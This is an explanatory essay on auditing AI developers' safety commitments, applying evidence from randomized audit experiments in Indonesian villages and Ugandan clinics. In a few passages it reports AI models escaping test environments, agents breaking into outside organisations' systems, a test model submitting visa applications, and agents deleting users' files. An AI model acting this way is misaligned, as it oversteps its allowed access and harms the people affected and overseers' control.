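# What randomized audit research implies for enforcing AI safety commitments

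## What have AI developers promised, and who checks it now?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, these companies have promised governments and the public that they will test their models for dangerous capabilities, add protections when the results are worrying, and disclose what they find. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since turned some of those promises into legal duties. Most of the evidence on whether a developer keeps its promises is inside the company, in test logs, internal messages and model versions that nobody outside has used.

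Economists have studied the same problem through field experiments with village projects, factories and taxpayers. They used a lottery to decide, for example, who faced an audit or who paid the auditor, then measured how much cheating remained. No known experiment of this kind covers AI developers, so anything the results imply for AI is an inference, stronger in some cases than in others. Judging that inference takes some knowledge of what developers have promised and who checks on them now.

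### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025 it had counted twelve published frameworks, which it compares in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework. The threats the frameworks most often cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

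Nine of the twelve documents set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new protections. Nine give conditions for holding back a release, and eight give conditions for stopping development. All twelve provide for some oversight and for later revision by the developer.

OpenAI's thresholds for biology and chemistry are an example of this mechanism. In the version METR compared, a model reaches the level "High" if it gives novices, meaning people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they could have done with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have suitable security controls while it develops the model, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model. A model reaches a further level, "Critical", if it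 could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out all the engineering of one without human intervention. At that level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

Each step involves considerable judgement. OpenAI picks the tests, decides how much help is "meaningful", and decides when it has minimized the risk "sufficiently". An outsider with access to the records could establish fairly easily whether a test took place before the release date, but two competent outsiders might disagree about whether the safeguards were sufficient. The thresholds also differ across companies. Anthropic's comparable level, CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), concerns a model that can "significantly help" people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them,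 and the definition contains no 2021 baseline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that xAI and the start-up Magic rely more on numerical benchmark scores, which are easier to verify than judgements but may be a poorer measure of the danger.

### Self-reported evaluations

The developer tests a model to find out whether it has reached a threshold. If the developer publishes the result or sends it to a regulator, the test is called a self-reported evaluation. Developers usually publish these results in a safety report, often called a system card, that comes out with the model.

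Anthropic reported several kinds of evidence about biological risk for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model. It ran uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help, tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and measured the model's accuracy on LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about biological research. In reports from the same period, OpenAI rated its o1-preview and o1-mini models "medium" risk because they could help experts plan the production of known biological threats. It described pre-safeguard versions of a later system, deep research, as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help.

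Newer models have long replaced these, but a reader of a system card is still in much the same position. The card gives scores and a conclusion. It seldom gives enough detail to work out how many attempts the testers made, which runs they left out, or whether they tested the version on sale. A model also looks safer than it is if testers prompt it badly or deny it the tools a real attacker would have. Specialists call drawing out what a model can do "elicitation", and seven of the twelve frameworks contain a commitment on it. A developer could get a reassuring result without falsifying anything, by putting less effort into elicitation.

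### From pledges to legal duties

The first round of promises was voluntary and had no legal force. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, pledged to the White House that they would have internal and outside experts test their models before release and would report publicly on what the models could and could not do. President Biden followed the pledges with an executive order on AI that, among other things, asked developers for safety evaluations, but President Trump rescinded it on the first day of his second term, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) recounts.

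In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks. Publication is the easiest promise to check, since anyone can look for the document, yet a year and a half after the summit METR counted twelve published frameworks from the twenty signatories.

California was the first American state to put such promises into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes, among other things, their capability thresholds and how they assess them. The duty to comply matters most, because it makes it unlawful for a company to ignore its own framework. But the company still writes that framework, and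 a vague one is easier to obey than a precise one. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the design as one in which the state trusts companies to choose their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims. Verification is the less developed part. The report says California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate and assess, and to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

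From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has a similar law that will also require a yearly audit from 2028.

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a public body the power to inspect AI models itself. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how the makers of the most powerful ones can meet them. For each serious danger, signatories of the code must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena (2026), in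 *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market and impose fines, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). OpenAI and Anthropic have received requests about incidents in which their AI agents broke into the systems of outside organisations. The Office wrote to them because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*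 (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents.

Martino Lena points out that providers still choose what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that no rule compels them to disclose that these are choices. Better access would not fix this, because an inspector who can see every file may still be checking a company against its own standard.

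### The White House accord of September 2026

Compliance with US federal AI safety policy remains voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). The order creates no licence or approval requirement (Built In, *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*).

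On 29 September, after several developers had disclosed that their models broke out of test environments, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears in later White House statements as SpaceX. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording. Each company undertakes to put four layers of control in place:

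- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and to models that enter computer systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work and that the company fixes any problem
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work as intended
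- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and sees to it that the company acts on them

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories accept in the text that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

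The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on a timetable with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording on the board is softer. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have the independent committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

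The December deadline is for hiring an auditor, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty, and the "critical areas" that the new controls should cover have not yet been defined, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The accord's wording, as reproduced by Webindia123, does not specify how much the auditor may see, and does not require the findings to be published or passed to the government. The auditor's report goes to a committee of the audited company's board.

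That wording also sets no qualifications for the auditor. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, describes a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her question is fair, although Schellman sells accredited AI assurance services and so stands to gain from stricter rules on who may do the work.

The task force has meanwhile started to press companies on incidents. After a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, the task force told developers to report any rogue behaviour and fix it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). One of its vice chairs is building a federal reporting system. Its leaders have warned that they will not tolerate "delayed notification", but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting in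 mid-October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force's 120 days to settle the government's approach end in February 2027.

The table sets out who can check the main claims a developer makes, as of early December 2026.

| Claim | The developer alone | An invited outside tester | A public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is below a capability threshold | Runs the tests and judges the result | Tests some models, on terms agreed with the developer | The European Commission may run its own evaluation; the US government may test a model if the developer offers it |
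| The tests drew out the model's full ability | Decides how hard to try | Can judge this only with deep access | The Commission could find out by testing the model itself |
| The safety controls work | Internal team due by 31 December | Auditor due by 31 December, with no date for a result | The Commission may demand documents |
| The company followed its own framework | Keeps the records | Sees them only by agreement | California can go to court over a breach, but carries out no routine inspections |
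| The company reported every serious incident | Finds the incident and decides whether it qualifies | No regular role | California receives the reports, and New York will from January; the Commission can ask for more |

Much of the right-hand column lists powers that authorities have rarely or never used. For most claims about most models, the developer's own word is still the main evidence. In an audit, as the term is used here, someone outside the organisation, with access to non-public information, examines whether its claims are true or whether it has met its duties. A tester who receives only the public version of a model has therefore not done an audit.

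### Why a lottery can show cause

If companies with external auditors have broken fewer promises in two years' time than companies without them, the auditors may not be the reason. Careful companies may be the ones that invite auditors in, and those companies would have broken fewer promises anyway.

A made-up example shows how misleading it can be to compare firms that volunteer for audits with firms that don't. Of 200 firms, 100 are careful and 100 are careless. One in ten careful firms breaks the rules, as do three in ten careless ones, and audits have no effect on either group. If 80 careful firms and 20 careless ones volunteer for an audit, 14 of the volunteers break the rules (8 careful and 6 careless), compared with 26 of the other 100 firms (2 careful and 24 careless). The audited firms break the rules about half as often, but only because more of them were careful to begin with.

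If a lottery picks the 100 firms instead, each group will contain about 50 careful and 50 careless firms. About 20 firms in each group will break the rules, and the comparison will correctly show no effect. If the audits had worked, fewer firms in the audited group would have broken the rules, and there would be no other systematic reason for the gap. A randomized experiment assigns a measure by lottery in this way so that researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the measure. The lottery evens out both the differences that researchers know about and those nobody has thought to record, such as how much a chief executive cares about safety.

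Luck can still produce a gap between audited and unaudited firms. With hundreds of firms, a large gap is very unlikely to be luck, and statisticians can calculate how unlikely. With only six developers, luck is much harder to rule out. If three of the six were going to break their promises whether or not they were audited, a lottery that sent auditors to three companies would leave all three offenders unaudited one time in twenty. The audits would then appear completely effective even though they had prevented nothing.

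When researchers can't assign organisations by lottery, they look for natural experiments, in which a rule or an accident has divided organisations in a way that resembles random assignment. An example is a law that applies only above a certain revenue. Such studies can be persuasive, but the researcher has to argue that the two groups were alike to begin with. Theory can show what a calculating company would do under given incentives, but it takes an experiment to find out whether real people behave that way.

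### Audit, detection, sanction

The threat of an audit can keep an organisation honest only if somebody audits it, the audit finds the violation and produces proof, and the violator then loses something as a result.

The first link has a probability, the audit probability, which is the chance that an auditor examines a given organisation, project or claim. The second has one too. The detection probability is the chance that an audit, once it happens, finds a violation and can prove it. The third link is the sanction, which covers whatever the violator loses when caught: a fine, a contract, permission to operate, reputation or office. Multiplied together they give the loss a violator should expect:

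*expected loss = audit probability × detection probability × sanction*

Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of being audited, an audit has a 20% chance of exposing a skipped safety test, and exposure would cost the developer $10 million. The expected loss from skipping the test is 0.5 × 0.2 × $10 million, or $1 million. It would be zero if any of the three factors were zero. If skipping the test gets the product out early and brings in $5 million, a company that cares only about money will skip it. Making the audit certain raises the expected loss to $2 million, which is still too little to deter the company. If audits also exposed the omission 80% of the time, the expected loss would be $8 million, and skipping the test would no longer be profitable.

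The arithmetic describes deterrence, in which organisations comply because they expect to be caught if they don't. Audits can also work by correction, when an auditor finds a fault and the organisation repairs it. Correction needs no sanction if the organisation wanted to comply and made a mistake. A developer whose testers misconfigured an evaluation may be glad to hear of it, but an audit finding tells a developer nothing new if it rushed a release on purpose.

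Under the White House accord, the first link, auditing, should soon be strong because all six signatories are due to have an auditor. The second, detection, depends on what the auditors may see, which nobody has settled. The accord sets no formal penalty, so the third link, punishment, depends on damage to a developer's reputation, which happens only if the findings become public. In California, a court can punish a developer that breaks its own framework, but the state has no scheduled inspections, so it has to learn of a breach from an incident report, an employee or the press. The EU has all three links on paper, and the Commission has begun with its mildest power, requesting information.

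## Do official audits reduce cheating more than monitoring by the community?

Someone has to check for violations before a violator can face consequences. An official body with legal powers, such as the EU's AI Office, could do this. The alternative is community monitoring, in which the people a failure would hurt, or the public at large, check without official powers. Community monitoring costs little, and people who stand to lose from cheating have a reason to look for it.

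In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken compared official audits with community monitoring in a randomized experiment on 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads. When villages knew they would be audited, about 30% less money went missing. Bringing more villagers into the meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect overall, though it seems to have reduced the theft of wages.

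### The roads and the lotteries

The money came from a national programme, funded by a World Bank loan, that paid for projects in about 15,000 villages a year. A typical village received around $8,800, more than its ordinary annual budget. An elected team of villagers bought sand, rocks and gravel, hired workers and surfaced an existing dirt road. The team received the money in three instalments. Before the second and third, it had to explain its spending at a public "accountability meeting", and those attending had to approve the account. Usually only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults came, and most of them belonged to the village elite.

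A dishonest team could agree with a supplier to list more rock on the receipt than the truck delivered, and split the extra money. It could also ask villagers to work unpaid, as is customary on public works in Java, and then bill the project for their wages.

In an ordinary year, the government's audit agency, BPKP, audited about 4% of these projects. Olken arranged for it to audit every project in 283 villages and left the audit probability at 4% in the other 325. He randomized by subdistrict, which typically contains 10 to 20 villages, because officials in neighbouring villages talk to each other. An official who heard that auditors were coming to the next village might have behaved better too, which would have made the comparison understate the effect. This does not seem to have happened across subdistrict borders, since unaudited villages close to an audited one lost as much money as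 those further away.

Villages in the audit group learned that they would be audited at a meeting held after they had fixed their budgets but before they had bought anything. A letter from BPKP followed about two months later. The auditors would go through the books, inspect the road and read out their findings at an open village meeting. A team that stole risked public disgrace, having to repay the money and losing future grants. It could also face prosecution in theory, but prosecutors rarely pursued village officials.

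A separate lottery assigned the community measures village by village. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, so a village head who writes the invitations can fill the room with supporters. In 199 villages, the project sent out 300 or 500 invitations before each of the three accountability meetings, enough for about half the households. In another 202 villages, each invitation came with an anonymous comment form asking for opinions on the project. Villagers returned the forms to a sealed box, and a research staff member read a summary aloud at the meeting. Another lottery decided whether schoolchildren carried the papers home or neighbourhood heads handed them out. The remaining 207 villages received neither invitations nor forms.

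### Measuring the missing money

Olken sent his own engineers to the villages in every group once the roads were finished, because the auditors' reports could not show how much theft the audits had prevented. BPKP rarely visited the comparison villages, and an auditor who had taken a bribe would have reported no wrongdoing.

The engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points along the road. They measured how much sand, rock and gravel each contained and scaled up by the road's length and width. Surveyors collected three to five prices for each material from suppliers and recent buyers outside the village, without mentioning the road programme until the end of the interview. They also asked workers which jobs had been paid and at what wage. Together these gave an estimate of what the road had really cost, which Olken compared with the village's accounts:

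*missing share = log(reported spending) − log(estimated actual spending)*

The difference between the logs can be read as a rough percentage. A village that reported spending $10,000 on a road that cost $8,000 to build would score 0.22, or about 22%.

Any building site loses some material, as sand blows off the truck and gravel sinks between the rocks. To find out how much loss was normal, the team built four 60-metre test roads, measured everything while it was still in the trucks, and had engineers estimate the quantities again between a week and a year after completion. After allowing for those losses, the team found that about 24% of spending was missing on average. The true level could be somewhat lower if the test roads understated normal waste. The gap between audited and unaudited villages depends much less on the allowance, because the team used the same one for both.

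The measurement was independent of the audits. The engineers did not work for BPKP or share their findings with it, and villagers did not know about the digging until the engineers arrived. A team could not prepare for the measurement, and bribing an auditor would not have changed it. About 12% of villages dropped out of the sample because the engineers could not match the accounts to a road they could measure, for instance where a village had combined the road and a school in one set of figures. Whether a village dropped out was unrelated to which anti-corruption measures it had received.

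### What certain audits achieved

In the comparison villages, 27.7% of reported spending on the main road items (sand, rocks, gravel and unskilled labour) was missing, compared with 19.2% in the audit villages. If audits had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time (p = 0.058).

The estimate is less stable than the headline figures suggest. Olken sorted the subdistricts into 50 groups, by district and years in the programme, and drew lots within each group. When he compares villages only with others in the same group, the effect on the main road items shrinks to 4.8 points, with a p-value of 0.12. This is partly because 13 groups had usable data only from audited villages or only from unaudited ones, so they could not contribute to this estimate.

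The evidence is stronger when he includes the culverts, retaining walls and other small works built with the roads. The drop is then about nine points under either method (p = 0.03 and 0.008). He puts the overall effect at about eight points. It is fairly well established that the audits reduced theft, but the size of the effect on the road alone is uncertain.

Even unaudited teams reported prices close to the market's, but they hid the missing money by claiming more material and labour than had gone into the road. Audited teams appear to have built better roads rather than just tidying up their books. In additional tables for *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2006) compares spending with the budgets that villages had fixed before the draw. Actual spending on the main items was about six points higher in audited villages, while reported spending barely differed, though neither gap is statistically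 significant. The improvement does not seem to come from more competent building, because aspects of quality that cost little, such as how well the surface was compacted, did not change.

Most of the reduction in theft seems to have come from the threat of an audit rather than from auditors' corrections. BPKP audited one village in each chosen subdistrict during construction, to show that it was serious. The other villages saw no auditor until the road was complete and the engineers had measured it. If audits had worked mainly by correction, the villages visited early should have done better, but Olken estimates that the early visit had practically no extra effect. When he excludes those villages, the audits still reduce missing spending on the main road items by 8.5 points in the simple comparison. However, the margin of error on the effect of the early visits is about nine points either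 way, so some correction may have taken place as well.

The benefits of the audits also exceeded their costs. Each audit cost $335 in cash, or $500 including the economic burden of the extra taxes and the value of villagers' time. *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of anti-poverty policy, gives the $500 figure. The benefits to the village, chiefly a longer-lasting road, came to $1,213. Olken then subtracts the $468 that corrupt officials no longer received, cautiously counting their loss as much as anyone else's. After subtracting the $500 cost, the net gain was $245 per village.

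This figure depends heavily on an estimate that each dollar's worth of stolen material costs road users $3.41 over the life of the road. A cruder comparison without that estimate still favours the audits, which prevented $468 of theft at a cost of $335, or $366 including villagers' time.

Audits have not worked everywhere. *Federal and state audits do not increase compliance* (De La O, Fernández-Vázquez and Martel García, 2023) reports this result from a field experiment on a grant programme for municipal infrastructure. Olken compared only two audit probabilities, 4% and 100%, so his results cannot show how much of the benefit a 25% or 50% chance would have brought.

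### Why a fifth still went missing

Teams that were certain auditors were coming still could not account for about 19% of the money. Bribery could explain this, although the auditors' reports did contain real information. The engineers tended to find less money missing in villages that the auditors had marked higher for administration. The auditors' marks for the physical state of the road had no clear relation to the missing money, even though they agreed reasonably well with the engineers' marks on the same checklist.

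BPKP reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages it audited. Most of the problems were procedural. Half the villages had not kept their daily spending ledger in the prescribed way, 38% had not followed the tendering rules and 28% lacked papers to show that materials had arrived. In one case, the auditors could not verify the purchase of 300 sacks of cement because there was no receipt. A missing receipt may be a sign of theft or of careless bookkeeping. The auditors rarely, if ever, had enough evidence for a prosecution.

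In the expected-loss formula, the audit probability had risen to 100%, but the detection probability was still low. The sanction was also weak for many officials, since it consisted mostly of embarrassment and the risk of losing office. The working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2005) reports that audits reduced missing spending by 31 points where the village head faced an election within two years. Election timing was not randomized, so other differences between the villages may have contributed. Still, officials with more to lose would probably take an audit more seriously.

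The auditors did not look at who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were about eight percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road than in unaudited ones, and relatives of the project's head about 14 points more likely. These are large increases, since only 30% of households overall had such work. Olken thinks officials were probably replacing one way of profiting from the project with another that the auditors would not notice. Teams under scrutiny may instead have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard, but Olken points out that villagers with many social ties, whom a team might also have trusted, gained no such advantage. He regards this evidence as only suggestive.

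### What happened when more villagers came to the meetings

The invitations brought about 15 more people to each meeting (roughly 40% more), nearly all of them villagers with no official position. Where there were comment forms, villagers returned about 140 completed forms per meeting. More people spoke, and the chance that a meeting would discuss a corruption-related problem rose by 2.7 percentage points, making it about 50% higher than in villages without invitations.

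Only 3% of meetings agreed on a serious response, such as replacing a supplier, demanding money back or asking for an outside audit. The comment forms raised that chance by 1.5 percentage points, and invitations alone did not raise it. Olken calculated that even if every additional serious response had ended all theft in its village, average missing spending would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

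The table gives the share of reported spending that was missing, first without each measure and then with it. The comparison group is all villages without a guaranteed audit for the audits, and all villages that received no invitations for the community measures.

| Measure | Main road items | Materials only | Unskilled wages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | 27.7% → 19.2% (p = 0.06) | 24.0% → 16.2% (p = 0.14) | 31.2% → 23.1% (p = 0.48) |
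| Invitations | 25.2% → 23.0% (p = 0.56) | 20.9% → 22.1% (p = 0.73) | 36.9% → 18.0% (p = 0.06) |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2% → 22.8% (p = 0.46) | 20.9% → 18.0% (p = 0.41) | 36.9% → 26.7% (p = 0.26) |

Neither community measure had a statistically significant effect on the total amount missing. In the villages that received invitations alone, missing wages fell by half, but missing materials did not change. Materials made up about two thirds of the cost of a road and unskilled labour only a fifth, so even a large drop in missing wages barely reduced the total.

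The well-known wage result isn't especially robust. Its p-value ranges from 0.02 to 0.10 depending on the method. A method that gives less weight to extreme villages produces a smaller drop that could easily be due to chance.

### Free-riding and elite capture

Olken attributes the difference between wages and materials to free-riding, which means leaving others to do a job that benefits everyone. A villager who disputes the gravel bill at a meeting may make an enemy of the village head, and shares any improvement in the road with some 2,500 other adults. A worker who worked unpaid and learns that the team billed the project for those hours can hope to recover the wages personally. Consistent with this, the invitations reduced wage theft less in villages where more of the workers came from elsewhere and so could not attend the meetings. But the lottery did not decide where workers came from,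 and Olken calls this part of the argument speculative.

Villagers may also have found it easier to see missing wages than missing gravel. Olken doubts this, because villagers' suspicions of corruption rose with inflated prices for materials and were unrelated to missing wages. But his later paper gives the explanation more weight. *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (Olken, 2009) shows that villagers could detect inflated prices but apparently not inflated quantities, which accounted for practically all the theft. Anyone in the village may know what a truckload of rock costs, but somebody has to dig to find out how many truckloads are in the road. Villagers might therefore have missed the theft even if they had every reason to check the materials.

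The experiment cannot show whether community members lacked the motive to look for cheating or the ability to detect it, and the two problems call for different remedies. Paying someone to look would address free-riding, but that person would still need access and skill to find anything. Professional auditors have the motive because it is their job, and they usually have more access and skill.

The other obstacle was elite capture, in which the people being monitored, or their allies, gain control of the monitoring. When schoolchildren carried the comment forms home, missing spending on the main road items was 17.9%, compared with 25.2% in villages without invitations or forms. The estimated effect is between five and nine percentage points, with p-values from 0.02 to 0.15. When neighbourhood heads, who had ties to the village government, handed out the same forms, missing spending did not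 fall. The completed forms were also more favourable in those villages, although more money was missing there. The heads had apparently given the forms to people likely to approve of the project.

A reanalysis of the same data, however, found that community monitoring worked almost as well as an audit when it bypassed the officials, but added nothing where an audit was already guaranteed. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, combined the two community measures and excluded the villages where neighbourhood heads had done the distributing. The share of spending that went missing was 30.3% with neither a guaranteed audit nor a community measure, 19.2% with an audit alone, 21.2% with a community measure alone and 20.1% with both. For the same effect, community monitoring cost about a third as much as an audit. The published version, Gonzalez,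 Harvey and Tzachrista (2025), estimates that community monitoring lost more than 90% of its effect in villages with a guaranteed audit.

Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that villagers who expected professional auditors saw less point in speaking up themselves. Invitations and forms led people to raise more problems at meetings in unaudited villages but not in audited ones. The threat of an audit may also have already stopped the theft that villagers were able to stop. Either way, the finding comes from dividing the villages into small groups long after the experiment. When Olken looks at all the villages, regardless of who delivered the invitations and forms, community measures again seem less effective on the main road items where an audit was due, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The reanalysis is a good reason to doubt that community monitoring is useless in general,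 but weaker evidence that audits discourage the public from monitoring. Later trials of community monitoring elsewhere have had mixed results.

### Which AI safety commitments resemble the gravel?

Customers are poorly placed to monitor a frontier developer's safeguards against catastrophe, much as villagers were with the materials in the road. If a company properly tests whether its model could help someone build biological weapons, everyone is a little safer, but no individual customer has a particular reason to check the testing, or any way to do so. Like the village accounts, a system card gives totals, and readers can't see the testing behind them any more than villagers could see the depth of rock under the road's surface.

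Faults that hurt individual users are more like the wages in the experiment, because someone whose files an AI agent has deleted, or whose private conversations a chatbot has leaked, has a personal loss to complain about. Public complaints should therefore do more to keep developers honest about these faults than about protection against catastrophe, which needs to be checked by professionals with access to the company's records. The direction of this difference is reasonably well supported, because free-riding and poor visibility are at least as serious for AI users as they were for villagers, but we can't estimate its size from the experiment.

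A personal stake may not be enough, though. The Javanese workers knew they had not been paid, but they couldn't know that somebody had stolen their wages until they learned that the project had been billed for those wages. They could find this out at meetings where the team presented its accounts. An AI user who has suffered a loss often can't tell whether it came from a one-off error or a fault that the company knew about and had promised to fix. Public incident records could help users tell the difference.

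Non-profit evaluators, academics and journalists also watch AI companies, and the villages had no equivalent. These organisations and individuals can make it their job to investigate catastrophic risks on everybody's behalf. A few well-funded groups might do what millions of users have no reason to do, so free-riding is a less serious obstacle than the size of the public suggests. However, everyone except the developers' own employees still lacks access.

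The audit result applies best to audits like BPKP's. The villages did not choose or pay their auditors, who read out their findings in front of the villagers. Olken's experiment is therefore better evidence for inspections by a public body that publishes its findings, which the EU's AI Office could carry out, than for the audits under the White House accord. The experiment did not test whether auditors who are hired by a company and report to its board would deter cheating.

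An audit of safety claims would probably also produce a larger share of paperwork findings than BPKP's did. BPKP's auditors mostly found missing receipts and badly kept ledgers, even though engineers can measure the materials in a road. A promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk gives an auditor nothing comparable to measure, so an AI auditor could find an incomplete test log and still be unable to prove that the company broke its promise. Regulators should expect many findings but few proven breaches, at least until developers write commitments that an outsider can measure.

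The cost-benefit figures from road audits do not apply to AI audits. Extra gravel makes a road last a little longer, so preventing part of the theft brings part of the benefit. With a dangerous model, one skipped test might matter more than all the tests that audits made a company run. The potential harm is also so much larger than the cost of an audit that a small deterrent effect could justify the expense, but that argument depends on estimates of the risk, which road experiments cannot provide.

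Elite capture may be the easiest part of the study to apply. Developers decide which outside testers get early access to a model, and often on what terms. They also run the internal channels through which employees raise concerns. Both arrangements let a company shape the feedback, as the neighbourhood heads did with the comment forms, so favourable feedback that arrives this way should carry less weight. A route that bypasses management, such as an employee's report straight to a regulator, resembles sending the forms home with schoolchildren. The case for such routes rests on one comparison within one experiment, but they cost little to set up.

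## When can watchdog groups, users and employees do the checking?

The Indonesian roads were a hard test for community monitoring, because villagers had little to gain personally from checking the gravel and no easy way to do it. A local clinic should be one of the easiest places for such monitoring to work, because a mother with a sick child has much more at stake and can tell whether the nurse turned up and whether there was any medicine.

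Researchers have tried having patients monitor their clinics in two randomized experiments in Uganda, ten years apart. In the first, about a third fewer young children died. The second covered almost four times as many clinics and found no effect on child deaths and no sign that patients had put more pressure on staff.

### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

*Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) studied 50 rural clinics in nine districts, half of them chosen by lottery for a monitoring programme. Local non-profits gave villagers and staff a report card on their clinic, held two rounds of meetings, and helped the two sides agree on what the staff would improve and how the villagers would keep watch. A year later, a survey of about 5,000 households showed that deaths among children under five were about 33% lower around the chosen clinics than around the others, and outpatient visits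 were 20% higher. Villagers there also monitored the staff more, and the staff appeared to work harder.

Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson (2017) reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* that the gains lasted with very little further help. They also tested a cheaper programme that encouraged villagers to participate but gave them no information about staff performance. That programme had no effect on the quality of care or on health.

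Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) ran the second trial, reported in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, and copied the original design as closely as they could. Their main comparison covers 187 health centres in 16 districts and 7,288 households. Each centre chosen for the programme received a report card that compared it with the district average. Facilitators discussed the card with about 100 villagers and, separately, with the staff. They then helped about 50 villagers and four staff members agree on a "social contract", and came back every six months to check on progress. The survey teams worked separately and didn't know which centres were in the programme.

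After 20 months, the quality of treatment had risen by 0.07 standard deviations and patients' satisfaction by 0.08. A standard deviation measures how widely results vary, and researchers conventionally call even 0.2 a weak effect. The most concrete improvement was that the chosen centres were about six percentage points less likely to have run out of key drugs. Villagers did not monitor the staff more or visit the centres more often, and child deaths did not fall. The trial was large enough to rule out all but very small effects on these outcomes.

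### Why the second trial found so little

Child deaths are rare, so chance can affect the results of a 50-clinic trial more than those of a 187-clinic trial, and the first result may have overstated the true effect. The long-run study doesn't resolve whether it did, because it followed up the same random assignment.

Raffler and colleagues put more weight on how much Uganda had changed. When the first trial began in 2004, about 117 of every 1,000 children died before age five. By 2014, when the second began, the figure was 59, which left fewer deaths that a better-run clinic could easily prevent. Similar programmes reduced child deaths in Uganda in 2004 and in Sierra Leone in 2012, where death rates were highest. Even in the second trial, deaths fell in the areas where child mortality had been highest. These comparisons are only suggestive, because countries differ in many ways and the researchers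 found the pattern within Uganda by dividing their sample into smaller groups.

The programme in Sierra Leone brought more people to the clinics but did not increase pressure from citizens. Researchers measured that pressure in five settings, and it rose only in the original trial. Some of the lives saved may therefore have depended less on villagers watching the staff than on sick people coming in for treatment. That makes *Power to the People* weaker evidence for monitoring in fields where people don't benefit just by turning up.

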